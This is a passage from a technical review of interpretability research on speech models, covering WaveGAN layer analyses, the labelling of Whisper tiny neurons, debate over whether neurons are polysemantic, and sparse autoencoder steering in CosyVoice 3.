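The high correlations just before the waveform partly result from how the generator works. Each value in layer 4 adds a scaled copy of a 25-sample filter to the waveform, so each moment of sound depends on only six or seven neighbouring time steps in layer 4. If all 64 feature maps stay at zero for longer than that, the output is silent, so a close match in timing between layer 4 and the waveform is almost unavoidable.

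Beguš, Zhou and Zhao (2023) caution in *Encoding of speech in convolutional layers and the brain stem* that correlations can appear even in untrained models. A useful baseline would be to keep the trained layers 1 to 4, give the last layer random filters and measure the correlations again. If intensity in layer 4 still correlated at about 0.8 with the new output, the original result would be weak evidence of what the generator had learned.

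Tones produced by the layers themselves could also inflate the agreement in pitch. *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (Pons, Pascual and colleagues, 2020) reports that transposed convolutions, the type WaveGAN uses, are prone to adding such tones. Donahue and colleagues found an artificial peak at 250 hertz in untrained generators, which is within the range of 60 to 300 hertz that Beguš and Zhou searched for pitch in the first WaveGAN. If the software picked up the same tone in layer 4 and in the waveform, the two pitch measurements would agree even if neither reflected the voice.

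### What the number of time steps allows

The early layers have too few time steps to represent the pitch of most voices. Layer 2 has 256 values over 1.024 seconds, or 250 per second. A wave needs at least two values per cycle, one for the high part and one for the low part, so the layer can represent frequencies only up to 125 cycles per second, a limit called the Nyquist frequency.

| Layer | Values in 1.024 seconds | Values per second | Nyquist frequency |
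|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 62.5 | 31 hertz |
| 2 | 256 | 250 | 125 hertz |
| 3 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 500 hertz |
| 4 | 4,096 | 4,000 | 2,000 hertz |
| Waveform | 16,384 | 16,000 | 8,000 hertz |

Beguš and Zhou give slightly higher limits, such as 128 hertz for layer 2, which correspond to an output of exactly one second. Either way, layer 2 could follow only the lowest adult voices, and layer 1 could follow none. Loudness changes much more slowly, so even layer 1 has enough time steps for it. The order in which loudness, pitch and formants appear is therefore partly fixed by the design before any training. (Most of the energy in an /s/ is above 2,000 hertz, so the hiss we hear can't be in layer 4 as a wave either. The last layer's filters have to add those frequencies.)

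The average curve may not show pitch even where the limit allows a layer to carry it as a vibration. If the deeper WaveGAN's ten convolutional layers each double the number of time steps, layer 6 has 1,024, enough for waves up to 500 hertz. Yet its correlation with the output's pitch was only 0.15.

Formants are also harder to explain. The first formant of a vowel is usually well below 1,000 hertz, which is within layer 4's range, but its values there correlated negatively with those in the output. Beguš and Zhou saw formants in that layer's spectrogram, but often at different frequencies than in the waveform. The second formant matched better, even though it sometimes exceeded the layer's limit. One possible reason for the mismatch is ReLU, which adds frequencies when it cuts off the negative half of a wave. A pure tone at 500 hertz, for example, gains energy at 1,000 and 2,000 hertz, which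 software could mistake for a formant. Beguš and Zhou suggest that extra layers with enough time steps for formants might improve these generators, but leave that for future work.

### Pitch without a vibration

An early layer can contain information about pitch even if the correlation is near zero. The later layers receive only layer 2's output, and the generator adds no randomness after its inputs, so layer 2's 256 feature maps must jointly determine the pitch and everything else about the output.

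The inner layers could encode a voice's pitch without vibrating at that rate. One feature map might hold steady at 0.2 for a low voice and 0.6 for a high voice, and later layers could convert this value into the right spacing between pulses. Different maps might be active for different pitch ranges. Two maps could also hold alternate points of the same wave, which would double the number of values per second. The Nyquist frequency limits a single series, such as one feature map or the average curve, but not a whole layer. Measuring the pitch of the average curve would miss all of these encodings.

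Beguš and Zhou acknowledge that the early layers might encode pitch abstractly. They argue against one simple version, in which an early layer oscillates at a fixed fraction of the true pitch, such as half. Halving every pitch value would not change its correlation with the true pitch, so the low correlations in layers 1 and 2 count against this version. To look for other codes, an experimenter could train a probe to predict the output's pitch from all the feature maps in layer 2, then test it on new outputs.

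### Do single feature maps have their own jobs?

Beguš and Zhou found that individual feature maps were "highly sporadic". The same map could seem to respond to different properties in different outputs, even when the outputs sounded similar.

To look for broader patterns, they generated 1,000 outputs from the first WaveGAN, half with *z*₁₁ set to −15 and half with it set to 15. For each of the 64 feature maps in layer 4, they averaged the activations across outputs to get a profile of when that map tends to be active. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the profiles into two groups by similarity.

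All the maps had a spike near the beginning, where an /s/ would be. Activity was low after that in one group, while the other had more spikes during the rest of the syllable. Beguš and Zhou conclude that the first group is almost exclusively for /s/, while the second also helps produce the stop and the vowel. They also looked at individual outputs. The first group was highly active during the hiss in one output with an /s/, and much less active than the second group in one without.

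This is reasonable evidence that the maps differ, but weaker evidence that they fall into two distinct types. The researchers set the algorithm to produce exactly two groups, so it would have done so even if the maps varied smoothly from one type to the other. Averaging also hides the sporadic behaviour that made single maps hard to interpret. A map that fires for the /s/ in half of the outputs and for the vowel in the other half would have a similar average profile to one that always fires for both.

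The /s/ also always came first in the training syllables, so a map for /s/ is hard to distinguish from a map for the start of a word. The example without an /s/ helps distinguish the two, because the first group was weak there even though the word still had a beginning. A more direct test would be to set the first group to zero and check whether the hiss disappears while the vowel stays intact. Šegedin and Beguš separated the hiss from the vowel similarly in the fully connected layer at the start of the generator. They also found considerable redundancy across channels, so removing one group might have little effect.

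Beguš and Zhou also traced four individual maps at a time as *z*₁₁ changed. These behaved much like the average curves, with a few spikes in layer 1 and separate noise, silence and voicing in layer 4. But the researchers had picked the maps whose shape changed least as *z*₁₁ moved away from −15, so these maps probably look more orderly than the rest. These examples don't justify the broader conclusion that the average represents what a layer encodes.

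### The same method in a classifier

A companion study, *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers in unsupervised acoustic word classification* (Beguš and Zhou, 2021), gives direct evidence that a network can represent a sound by the level of activity instead of the shape of a wave. Beguš and Zhou averaged the feature maps in a Q-network, the part of ciwGAN that estimates the code from the sound. This network shortens the waveform layer by layer, so its first layer is closest to the sound. It uses Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them.

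They trained the system on eight words, then gave the Q-network 1,067 recordings kept out of training. In the early layers, the average curves followed the waveform closely. By the fifth layer, they were more abstract. The curve for "ask" differed in shape from those for all seven other words, but its overall level differed significantly from only three. Sounds didn't always appear as high activity. In one recording of "dark", the bursts of the stops appeared as high values in the fifth layer but as a dip in the fourth.

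The researchers also compared the /s/ of "ask" with the "sh" of "wash", using 60 recordings of each. In the first layer, the two sounds produced curves with clearly different shapes. By the fourth layer, the shapes no longer differed significantly, but "sh" had a lower overall level, a difference that someone looking only for a hiss-like pattern would have missed.

The /s/ of "ask" comes before a /k/, while the "sh" of "wash" ends the word, so some of the difference in level could come from the neighbouring sounds. A second network, trained on all the words in TIMIT, also had lower values for "sh", but the researchers tested it with the same two words.

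### New generators trained on English and Spanish

Beguš and colleagues later used the averaging method on four newly trained WaveGANs, two for English syllables and two for Mexican Spanish ones. They searched for inputs that made each generator produce something close to a synthetic "ba" and got 74 usable outputs. The layer 4 curves again had a clear peak for each cycle of the vowel, so this feature doesn't depend on one particular training run.

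They then measured the delay between each peak in the waveform and the matching peak in layer 4. In several cycles, the layer's peak came 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds (about three to five time steps) later in the Spanish models than in the English ones. Four of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant, and two remained so after correction for the number of tests. The researchers compared this with recordings of human brain-stem activity, in which one peak came 0.9 milliseconds later in Spanish speakers than in English speakers.

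The direction of the difference between the models depends on how the researchers processed the sound. Since ReLU leaves only positive values in layer 4, they had also made the negative parts of the waveform positive before looking for peaks. Without this step, the difference between the languages was still significant but went in the opposite direction. The layer's timing seems to vary with the training language, but its resemblance to the brain recordings is much less certain.

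### What the convolutional layers can do alone

None of these experiments separates what the convolutional layers have learned from the effect of the fully connected layer that feeds them. *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs* (Ferenc Šegedin, 2025) separates the two by skipping the fully connected layer and feeding random numbers into the convolutional layers.

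In a standard ciwGAN, which has 1,024 channels in the fully connected layer, feeding random numbers to the convolutional layers produced almost nothing that resembled speech. Ferenc Šegedin then trained a version with only 8 channels. It could still generate words in the normal way, and random numbers produced strings of recognisable speech sounds. With so few channels, random inputs are more likely to resemble those the convolutional layers received during training.

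Ferenc Šegedin then tested whether these strings followed a pattern in the training words. One 8-channel model learned six words in which /s/ never comes directly before a vowel, such as "scope" and "past". Another learned the same list with three words replaced by "bossy", "sap" and "six", in which it does. Šegedin measured the gap between the end of each /s/ and the start of voicing in the following vowel, using 200 outputs for each model and method. In normal outputs, the gap was about 21 milliseconds longer in the model trained without /s/ directly before a vowel. Random inputs gave a similar result, which suggests that the convolutional layers had themselves learned which sounds can follow an /s/.

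The evidence that they don't need the fully connected layer is weaker. With random inputs, the difference between the two models shrank by an estimated 8 milliseconds, to about 13. This change was not statistically significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 19 milliseconds to an increase of 3, so the fully connected layer could account for most of the original difference or none of it. Also, only one model was trained for each set of words, and Ferenc Šegedin marked all the outputs by hand.

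## Does a unit labelled with one sound respond only to that sound?

Beguš and Zhou found it hard to label WaveGAN's feature maps because the same map could seem to do different things in different outputs. This problem is easier to study in Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper speech recogniser, because two researchers have searched through its neurons and listened to the sounds that activate them. The model has 39 million parameters, about twice as many as WaveGAN's generator. Studying its neurons can show how far to trust a label such as "sh", but not whether a neuron in a generator helps to produce that sound, because Whisper tiny only transcribes speech.

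### Fifty neurons and their labels

Whisper's encoder turns a recording into a series of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds, and its decoder turns these vectors into a transcript. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Ellena Reid (2023) examined the first 50 of the 1,536 neurons in the third of the encoder's four layers. She ran 10,000 two-second clips through the model and found the ones that activated each neuron most strongly. Then she turned up the volume around the moment of peak activation and listened for a sound that the clips had in common.

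| Type of label | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One speech sound | 23 | "m", "s", "p" |
| Two or more alternative sounds | 9 | "j/ch/sh", "b/d", "vowels" |
| Several sounds in a row | 5 | "st", "the", "eer" |
| Other noises | 3 | A microphone turning on |
| No label | 10 | – |

The labels are informal and use letters instead of phonemes, so "c/q" may be a single sound, /k/, and "th" could be the first sound of "thin" or of "this". Three of the 50 neurons have the label "w". Reid gives no score for how well each label fits.

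LessWrong user EllenaR found a neuron for "f" in the encoder's last layer, but also neurons for longer stretches of speech, such as "said" and "way/wait". In reply to a comment on the forum, she said she couldn't find any recognisable sounds in the first two layers and guessed that the neurons there respond to patterns of frequencies.

Labelling a neuron by the sound playing when it is most active makes sense only if its activity at each moment reflects the sound at that moment. That may not hold, because attention can move information from one part of a recording to another. To test this, Reid took a clip beginning "hot ones. The show where celebrities answer hot questions" and replaced the encoder's final vectors for the first second with those for an empty recording. The transcript lost "hot ones" and was otherwise unchanged. Replacing the vectors for a half-second stretch later in the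 clip removed only "answer hot questions". Most of the information about a word therefore seems to stay close to where the word occurs, although one or two of the six attention heads in each layer attend to more distant parts of the recording.

Sadov repeated the search in 2024 and reports that the strongest activations again matched Reid's labels. He examined the same neurons in the same trained model, so he checked whether Reid had heard the sounds correctly, but not whether another training run would produce similar neurons.

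### A neuron for numbers, or for "th"?

Reid also looked at neurons in the decoder's first layer, where the strongest examples seemed to share a meaning. One neuron's top ten clips included "I'm a steak", "cheese", "this salad" and "for lunch", so she labelled it food-related. Another responded to verbs for moving things, such as "throw" and "knock".

A third neuron has the label "Numbers (particularly *th)". Its top ten transcripts include "the 8th", "the 20th" and "3,000". All ten except "Amen Perth" contain a number. But when read aloud, all ten except "at 5" contain a "th" sound, since "3,000" is read as "three thousand".

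Both labels fit nine of the ten examples, so we can't tell from these examples which is better. Clips of "seven" and "twenty", which are numbers without a "th", would help, as would clips of "teeth" and "mother", which contain a "th" but aren't numbers. The neuron might also respond to the written ending "-th", which the decoder produces as text.

### What weaker activations respond to

Some encoder neurons seemed to respond to a single phoneme when Reid listened only to the examples that activated them most strongly, but examples with lower activations contained other sounds. For neuron 1, she gives clips of "sh", "ch" and "j" from different ranges of activation, and for neuron 3, clips of "c" and "g". She concludes that these neurons are polysemantic.

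Sadov heard a similar mixture for neuron 1, including "tr", "dr" and "s", but considered it weaker evidence against the idea that the neuron stands for one sound. All these sounds resemble "j", so the neuron might represent only "j", with a high activation meaning that a "j" is almost certain and a lower one that it is possible.

Precision and recall describe the disagreement more exactly. Precision is the share of a neuron's firings that occur on the labelled sound, and recall is the share of the sound's occurrences for which the neuron fires. In an invented example, a neuron is labelled "sh", and the test recordings contain 100 examples each of "sh", "ch" and "j", along with thousands of other sounds.

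| The neuron fires if its activation is above | "sh" | "ch" | "j" | Other sounds | Precision for "sh" | Recall for "sh" | Precision for "sh, ch or j" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 85 | 70 | 130 | 25% | 95% | 66% |

Listening only to the strongest clips gives the result in the first row, where "sh" looks like a perfect label. At that row's threshold, the neuron doesn't fire for 80 percent of the "sh" sounds, but a listener can't discover this because the strongest clips don't include those sounds. At a threshold of 1, half of the firings are for other sounds, and "sh, ch or j" is a much better label.

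### When the label depends on the recordings

Even the examples that activate a unit most strongly can change with the choice of data. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) drew attention to this problem in BERT, a text model, as an "interpretability illusion". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites their work as evidence that the explanation of a neuron can change with the dataset.

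The same thing could easily happen with speech. Suppose a unit responds to any sudden burst of high-frequency noise. In a collection of audiobooks, the clips that activate it most might all contain "ch" sounds. In kitchen recordings, they might contain clinking plates. Either set of clips would support a clear label that is too narrow.

Reid acknowledges that her labels may depend on her dataset. She suggests instead adjusting a sound until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. This could reveal a response to something missing from the recordings, but the result might be unlike any familiar sound. A simpler check is to choose a label using one collection of recordings and measure its precision and recall on another.

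### Why negative activations also marked "m"

Sadov found that neuron 0, which has the label "m", also had its most negative activations during "m". If its activation measured how much "m" was present, strongly negative values should mean that there was no "m". For neuron 1, the isolated negative activations mostly occurred during "s", and values between −0.17 and −0.15 often came just before and after a strong positive peak. He took this "bookending" as evidence that the neuron doesn't represent its sound in a simple, linear way.

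The shape of GELU, the function that Whisper applies to each neuron, suggests a simpler explanation. Neither Reid nor Sadov proposes or tests it, so what follows is an inference from the formula,

GELU(*x*) = *x* Φ(*x*).

Here *x* is the neuron's input, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a random number from a standard normal distribution is below *x*. For a large positive input, Φ(*x*) is close to 1, so the output is almost equal to the input. For a very negative input, Φ(*x*) is so small that the output is close to zero. In between, the output reaches a minimum of about −0.17 at an input of about −0.75.

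The most negative output therefore doesn't come from the most negative input. Suppose the neuron's input is −3 during most speech and rises to 3 during an "m":

| Moment | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the "m" | −3 | −0.004 |
| As the "m" begins | −0.75 | −0.17 |
| Middle of the "m" | 3 | 3.00 |
| As the "m" ends | −0.75 | −0.17 |
| After the "m" | −3 | −0.004 |

The input passes through the dip once as it rises to the peak and again as it falls, which would produce the bookends. An indistinct "m" might raise the input only as far as −0.75, which would produce one of the most negative outputs possible and no positive peak. In both cases a search for the most negative activations would find "m", even though the input rises when an "m" is present and falls when it's absent. The "s" sounds that gave neuron 1 negative activations could also be partial matches, similar enough to "sh"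 to raise the input but not by enough to make the output positive.

Sadov's numbers fit this explanation well. His bookends are between −0.17 and −0.15, the lowest values GELU can produce. Any input between about −1.09 and −0.47 gives an output in that range.

This explanation depends on the neuron's input usually being well below −0.75. Even then, the input could jump over the dip in a single 20-millisecond step, so we shouldn't expect negative values on both sides of every peak. Recording each neuron's input just before GELU would show whether the explanation is right. If it is, the input should be higher during the negative "m" examples than during most other speech.

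The dip still has some effect, because later layers receive only the output. But an output of −0.17 is small next to a peak of 3. A GELU neuron's most negative activations mostly occur when the input is near −0.75, so they should not count as evidence of a second meaning.

### Cammarata's case that most neurons have one job

Researchers who study text and image models now disagree about whether neurons like these really have several meanings. The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons has been superposition, in which any features that are rarely active together can share a neuron, so its combination of meanings would be largely arbitrary.

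Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this explanation is mostly wrong. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, and helped produce some of the evidence he now disputes. He believes neurons usually group related things and that researchers have missed the relation.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now says that both contain a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. These further cases matter because almost any two things have something in common if we look for it afterwards. The V-shape explanation is convincing to the extent that it predicts the neuron's responses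 to images that weren't used to come up with it.

Cammarata also describes how a neuron can come to detect patterns that look unrelated. One neuron in a text model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this "recursive generalization". Each step is reasonable, but someone who sees only "iy" and "do it yourself" might think the combination is arbitrary.

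He estimates that roughly 90 percent of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a text model with about 32 billion parameters, have one main function. Another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He calls the audit preliminary.

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. The neurons in Qwen3-32B multiply two numbers together, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts the two sides separately, so a neuron that responds to boats on one side and music on the other would count as two poles with one job each. If 90 percent of poles have one main job and the two sides are independent, only about 81 percent of neurons would have one main job on each side, and those two jobs could still be different. Whisper's neurons have no strong negative side, since GELU's output never falls below −0.17.

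A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI studied GPT-2 XL, an older text model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, it found only 1.7 percent of them interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata has since returned to the model, and the Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 4 percentage points.

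The increase from 1.7 to 70 percent is harder to interpret because both the tools and the way of judging a neuron changed. The often repeated increase from 1.7 to 90 percent also compares two different models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly says that it isn't a like-for-like comparison.

### How loosely can we define one meaning?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he doesn't think the work significantly changes the overall picture.

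The essay gives him some grounds for this. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata suggests that when a neuron has two or three meanings, we should regard them as a group, because the network treats them as similar. Cammarata also acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as "one thing" and on whether weak activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When Cammarata looked more closely at smaller sets and considered only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons seemed free of arbitrary mixtures.

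Reid's 50 neurons show how much the definition can matter:

| What counts as one meaning | Neurons that qualify |
|---|---|
| One speech sound | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| One sound or a set of alternative sounds | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Any label for speech, including sequences | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Any label at all | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The neurons and recordings are the same in every row, but the result ranges from 46 to 80 percent depending on the rule, so a percentage means little unless the rule is stated. These figures can't be compared directly with Cammarata's, because Reid's labels come from the strongest examples and she used her own standards.

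Nanda has another objection that would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron could have a clear main function and still contribute to something unexpected in combination with others. A rare second function may not matter to someone who wants to know what the neuron usually does, but it may matter most to someone who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour.

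### Tests published since the essay

In November 2026, Cammarata and four colleagues published the technical paper he had promised. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different text model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's activity by the role it played in the model's computation, rather than by how similar the texts that activated it looked. They found that most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but acknowledged that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

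They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95 percent of the time. This is a fairly easy test. The label "sh" would probably do well for Whisper's neuron 1 if we compared its strong activations with random moments of speech, since most of those contain no hiss. It would do much worse if we compared them with "ch" and "j" sounds instead.

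In a harder test, they used the descriptions to simulate how strongly a neuron would respond to each token, concentrating on its high activations. Putting these simulated values in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired in this way, so the descriptions captured much, but not all, of what the neurons contributed.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether weak activations matter by removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9 percent. If the same were true of Whisper tiny, neuron 1's weaker responses to "ch" and "j" sounds might have little effect on the transcript.

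This may not carry over to small models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply posted on LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) measured what share of neurons had to be kept for each token in 23 text models to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share was 37.9 percent for the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, and 21.5 percent for the largest, with 27 billion. It also fell with size in the other three families of ordinary, or dense, models. Weaker activations may therefore matter more in small models, although none of the models tested processed speech.

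The number of neurons needed still grew with model size, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Clear labels would make each neuron easier to understand, but understanding a larger model would mean considering far more neurons at once.

In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions how selective the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are. In this mixture-of-experts model, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons. In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity arose because the router had already grouped similar tokens together. Similarly, any neuron would look like a perfect "sh" neuron if we tested it only on clips of "sh". inneratom-ai had not yet checked for this effect in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and notes that this model's router depends much less on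 which token it receives.

None of this directly tests the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main function. By the end of November 2026, inneratom-ai had announced a labelling study to test it but had not published the results.

### Looking at what a neuron adds

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have the same effect on a model's output each time. Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes a text model's neurons fire and what those neurons contribute to its output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The program is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone.

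They report that neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. This does not show that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron that added one concept in one sentence and an unrelated concept in another would not count.

It also helps to look at what Whisper's neuron 1 outputs. An encoder neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Neuron 1 therefore sends later layers the same signal for "sh", "ch" and "j", varying only in strength. Strength alone can't reliably separate the three sounds, because an indistinct "sh" might produce the same activation as a clear "ch".

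Later layers would have to combine neuron 1 with other neurons to distinguish the sounds that share it. One candidate in Reid's table is neuron 18, which is labelled only "ch". If both neurons are active, the sound may be a "ch", and if only neuron 1 is active, it may be a "sh" or a "j". The labels don't show whether Whisper works this way.

### Do "sh", "ch" and "j" count as one meaning?

The Qwen, GPT-2 and Llama audits concern text models, so we can't use them to estimate how often neurons in speech models have one meaning. They do raise the question of whether closely related sounds should count as one thing.

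It makes phonetic sense to group "sh", "ch" and "j", because all three contain a hiss made just behind the ridge above the upper teeth. A "ch" is a /t/ that runs into a "sh", and a "j" is a /d/ that runs into the sound in the middle of "measure", which is a "sh" with vibrating vocal folds. Many English speakers also pronounce the start of "train" rather like "ch" and the start of "drain" rather like "j", which would explain why Sadov heard "tr" and "dr" among neuron 1's examples.

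English grammar also groups these sounds together, along with /s/ and /z/. The plural ending adds a syllable after any of them, as in "dishes", "matches", "judges" and "buses". Phoneticians call them sibilants. A neuron that responded to all sibilants would still have a single meaning.

But the differences between the sounds also matter, because a recogniser that relied on neuron 1 alone would confuse "sheep", "cheap" and "jeep". A sibilant unit would also be almost useless for making a generator produce "cheap" instead of "sheep", however consistently the unit behaved. Calling it a "sh" unit would be a mistake even if its strongest examples all contained "sh".

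The mixed labels in Reid's table fit Cammarata's view better than arbitrary superposition. Sounds such as /m/ and /s/ rarely occur at exactly the same moment, so under superposition they could share a neuron about as easily as "sh" and "ch" do. Yet all nine of the labels with alternatives combine similar sounds, such as "b/d" and "e/i". This evidence has two weaknesses:

- **The unlabelled neurons:** If a neuron responded to an arbitrary mixture, Reid might have heard nothing in common between its examples and left it without a label. Any arbitrary mixtures could be among those ten.
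- **Similar input:** "Sh" and "ch" have similar frequencies, so even a neuron with random weights would tend to respond to both. Listening to neurons in an untrained copy of Whisper would show how much of the grouping comes from training.

When Cammarata trained smaller versions of an image model, their neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions developed separate neurons for particular kinds. If speech models behave similarly, a sibilant neuron in Whisper tiny should correspond to separate "sh", "ch" and "j" neurons in the larger Whisper models. A researcher could test this by measuring each neuron's precision and recall for the three sounds in every Whisper model, using the same recordings and several thresholds.

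## What has been found inside small text-to-speech models?

If a neuron responds equally to "sh", "ch" and "j", its activation alone isn't enough for later layers to distinguish those sounds. Researchers looking for more specific units in text-to-speech models have mostly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search for directions in the residual stream instead of single neurons. In June 2026, Koriagin and colleagues applied this method to the half-billion-parameter language model in CosyVoice 3. They found features that seem to respond to phonemes, words, laughter and the speaker's gender, and changed three features during generation to see how the speech changed.

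### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE works in two steps, which Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, write in essentially this form:

*z* = TopK(ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*))

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*.

In the first equation, *x* is the residual-stream vector for one token. The matrix *E* turns *x* into one score for each dictionary entry, and *b* and *c* are learned offsets. After ReLU, TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the others to zero.

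The second equation rebuilds the vector. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction in the residual stream. Suppose a tiny SAE has four features with scores of 0.2, 3.1, −0.5 and 1.4, and *k* is 2. Then *z* is (0, 3.1, 0, 1.4), and the rebuilt vector is *b* plus 3.1 times the second column plus 1.4 times the fourth.

Training minimizes the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*, plus a term that encourages the SAE to use entries that would otherwise stay inactive. Nothing in this process refers to phonemes or words, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

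Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs at several layers, each with 16,384 features. They used a variant called BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens, here to an average of 50 per token. They trained on about 250 million tokens from Emilia, a large speech dataset. These would have covered about 2,800 hours if they had all been speech tokens. The two matrices of each SAE together contain about 29 million weights, more than the whole WaveGAN generator.

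### Text features, audio features and mixed features

In CosyVoice 3, the text and the speech tokens form a single sequence. Koriagin and colleagues replayed recordings through the model and found the 20 tokens that activated each feature most strongly, to see whether it responds to text, speech or both. They labeled a feature as audio if at least 80 percent of these were speech tokens, as text if at most 20 percent were, and as mixed otherwise.

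| Layer | Audio | Text | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input embeddings) | 45.1% | 12.3% | 42.6% |
| 20 | 74.3% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| 23 (final layer) | 14.3% | 83.1% | 2.6% |

Mixed features are most common at layer 12, where they make up 47.3 percent. Koriagin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers combine text and speech, while layers 16 to 20 mainly represent the sound to be generated.

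The change between layers is more informative than the percentages themselves. A four-second sentence has 100 speech tokens but perhaps only 15 text tokens, so a feature that fired at random would usually count as audio. A mixed feature also need not connect a word with its sound, since over 40 percent of features are already mixed at layer 0, before attention has moved any information between tokens.

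The return to text at layer 23 is surprising, because the model uses this layer to choose the next speech token. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the final layer shifts back towards the vocabulary of the original text model. But they note that their sequences for this layer were much shorter and contained mostly text positions. With such sequences, the rule would find mostly text features whatever the layer represents, so the test needs to be repeated with the same tokens at every layer.

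### What the label scores mean for phonemes

Koriagin and colleagues labelled the features with Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that accepts text and sound. They gave it the five strongest examples for each feature, and it produced a one-sentence description of what the examples had in common. For audio features, the examples were one-second clips centred on the active token.

To test a label, they gave it to Gemini again with some of the feature's weaker examples and some examples from other features. Gemini rated how well each example fitted the label. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that an example of the feature gets a higher rating than an example from another feature, so guessing would give 0.5. At layer 20, they tested all 668 mixed features and 668 of each other kind.

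| Kind of feature | AUROC at layer 20 | Range across tested layers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.921 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Audio | 0.653 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Mixed | 0.558 | 0.53–0.69 |

With a typical audio label, Gemini therefore picks the right clip from a pair only about two times in three. But the phoneme labels for /k/, for "ing" and for "if" or "ef" all have a perfect score of 1.000, as does the label for a mixed feature for the word "middle".

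These are selected examples from a layer with about 12,000 audio features, and each test may have used very few clips. For example, another reported score, a balanced accuracy of 0.917, would result from one mistake among twelve clips, with six from the feature and six from elsewhere. The comparison clips also came from unrelated features, so a feature that responds to /k/, /g/ and /t/ could get a perfect score for the label "/k/", just as Whisper's neuron 1 could for "sh".

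Gemini both wrote and scored the labels, so its mistakes could raise the scores. If it consistently misidentifies a sound, the label and the ratings will agree even though both are wrong. Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using human listeners and a different scoring model.

A feature can have a clear meaning and still score poorly, because a one-second clip usually contains ten or more phonemes and Gemini has to work out which one matters. Aparin and colleagues had a similar problem with SAEs trained on Whisper and HuBERT, which process speech but don't generate it. One feature responded to the sound "ba", but their automatic system labelled it "a man is speaking".

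In another test, Aparin and colleagues aligned recordings with their phonemes instead of using automatic listening. They labeled a feature with a phoneme if it filled more than half of the frames in which the feature fired. On new recordings, at least one active feature had the correct label in 92 percent of frames for Whisper and 89 percent for HuBERT. This measure is lenient because each frame has about 50 active features and only one needs the correct label. Still, the same alignment would test CosyVoice 3's /k/ feature much more clearly than Gemini's ratings do.

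### Steering laughter, gender and speech rate

To steer the speech, Koriagin and colleagues calculated the SAE's activations for each speech token, then changed a chosen feature's activation from *z* to

*z*′ = *z* + α*sm*.

Here α is the steering strength, *s* is 1 or −1 and sets the direction, and *m* is a typical scale for that feature's activation. They rebuilt the residual-stream vector from the changed activations and let the model continue. They did not alter the text positions. They tested features from layer 20 with ten texts in each of 40 voices.

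| Feature | Measurement | No steering | Steered down | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14834: laughter | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | – | 0.791 (α = 60) |
| 11402: speaker gender | Probability that the voice is male | 0.629 | 0.944 (α = −50) | 0.063 (α = 50) |
| 3024: speech rate | Duration of voiced speech | 3.96 s | 10.57 s (α = −50) | 2.75 s (α = 50) |

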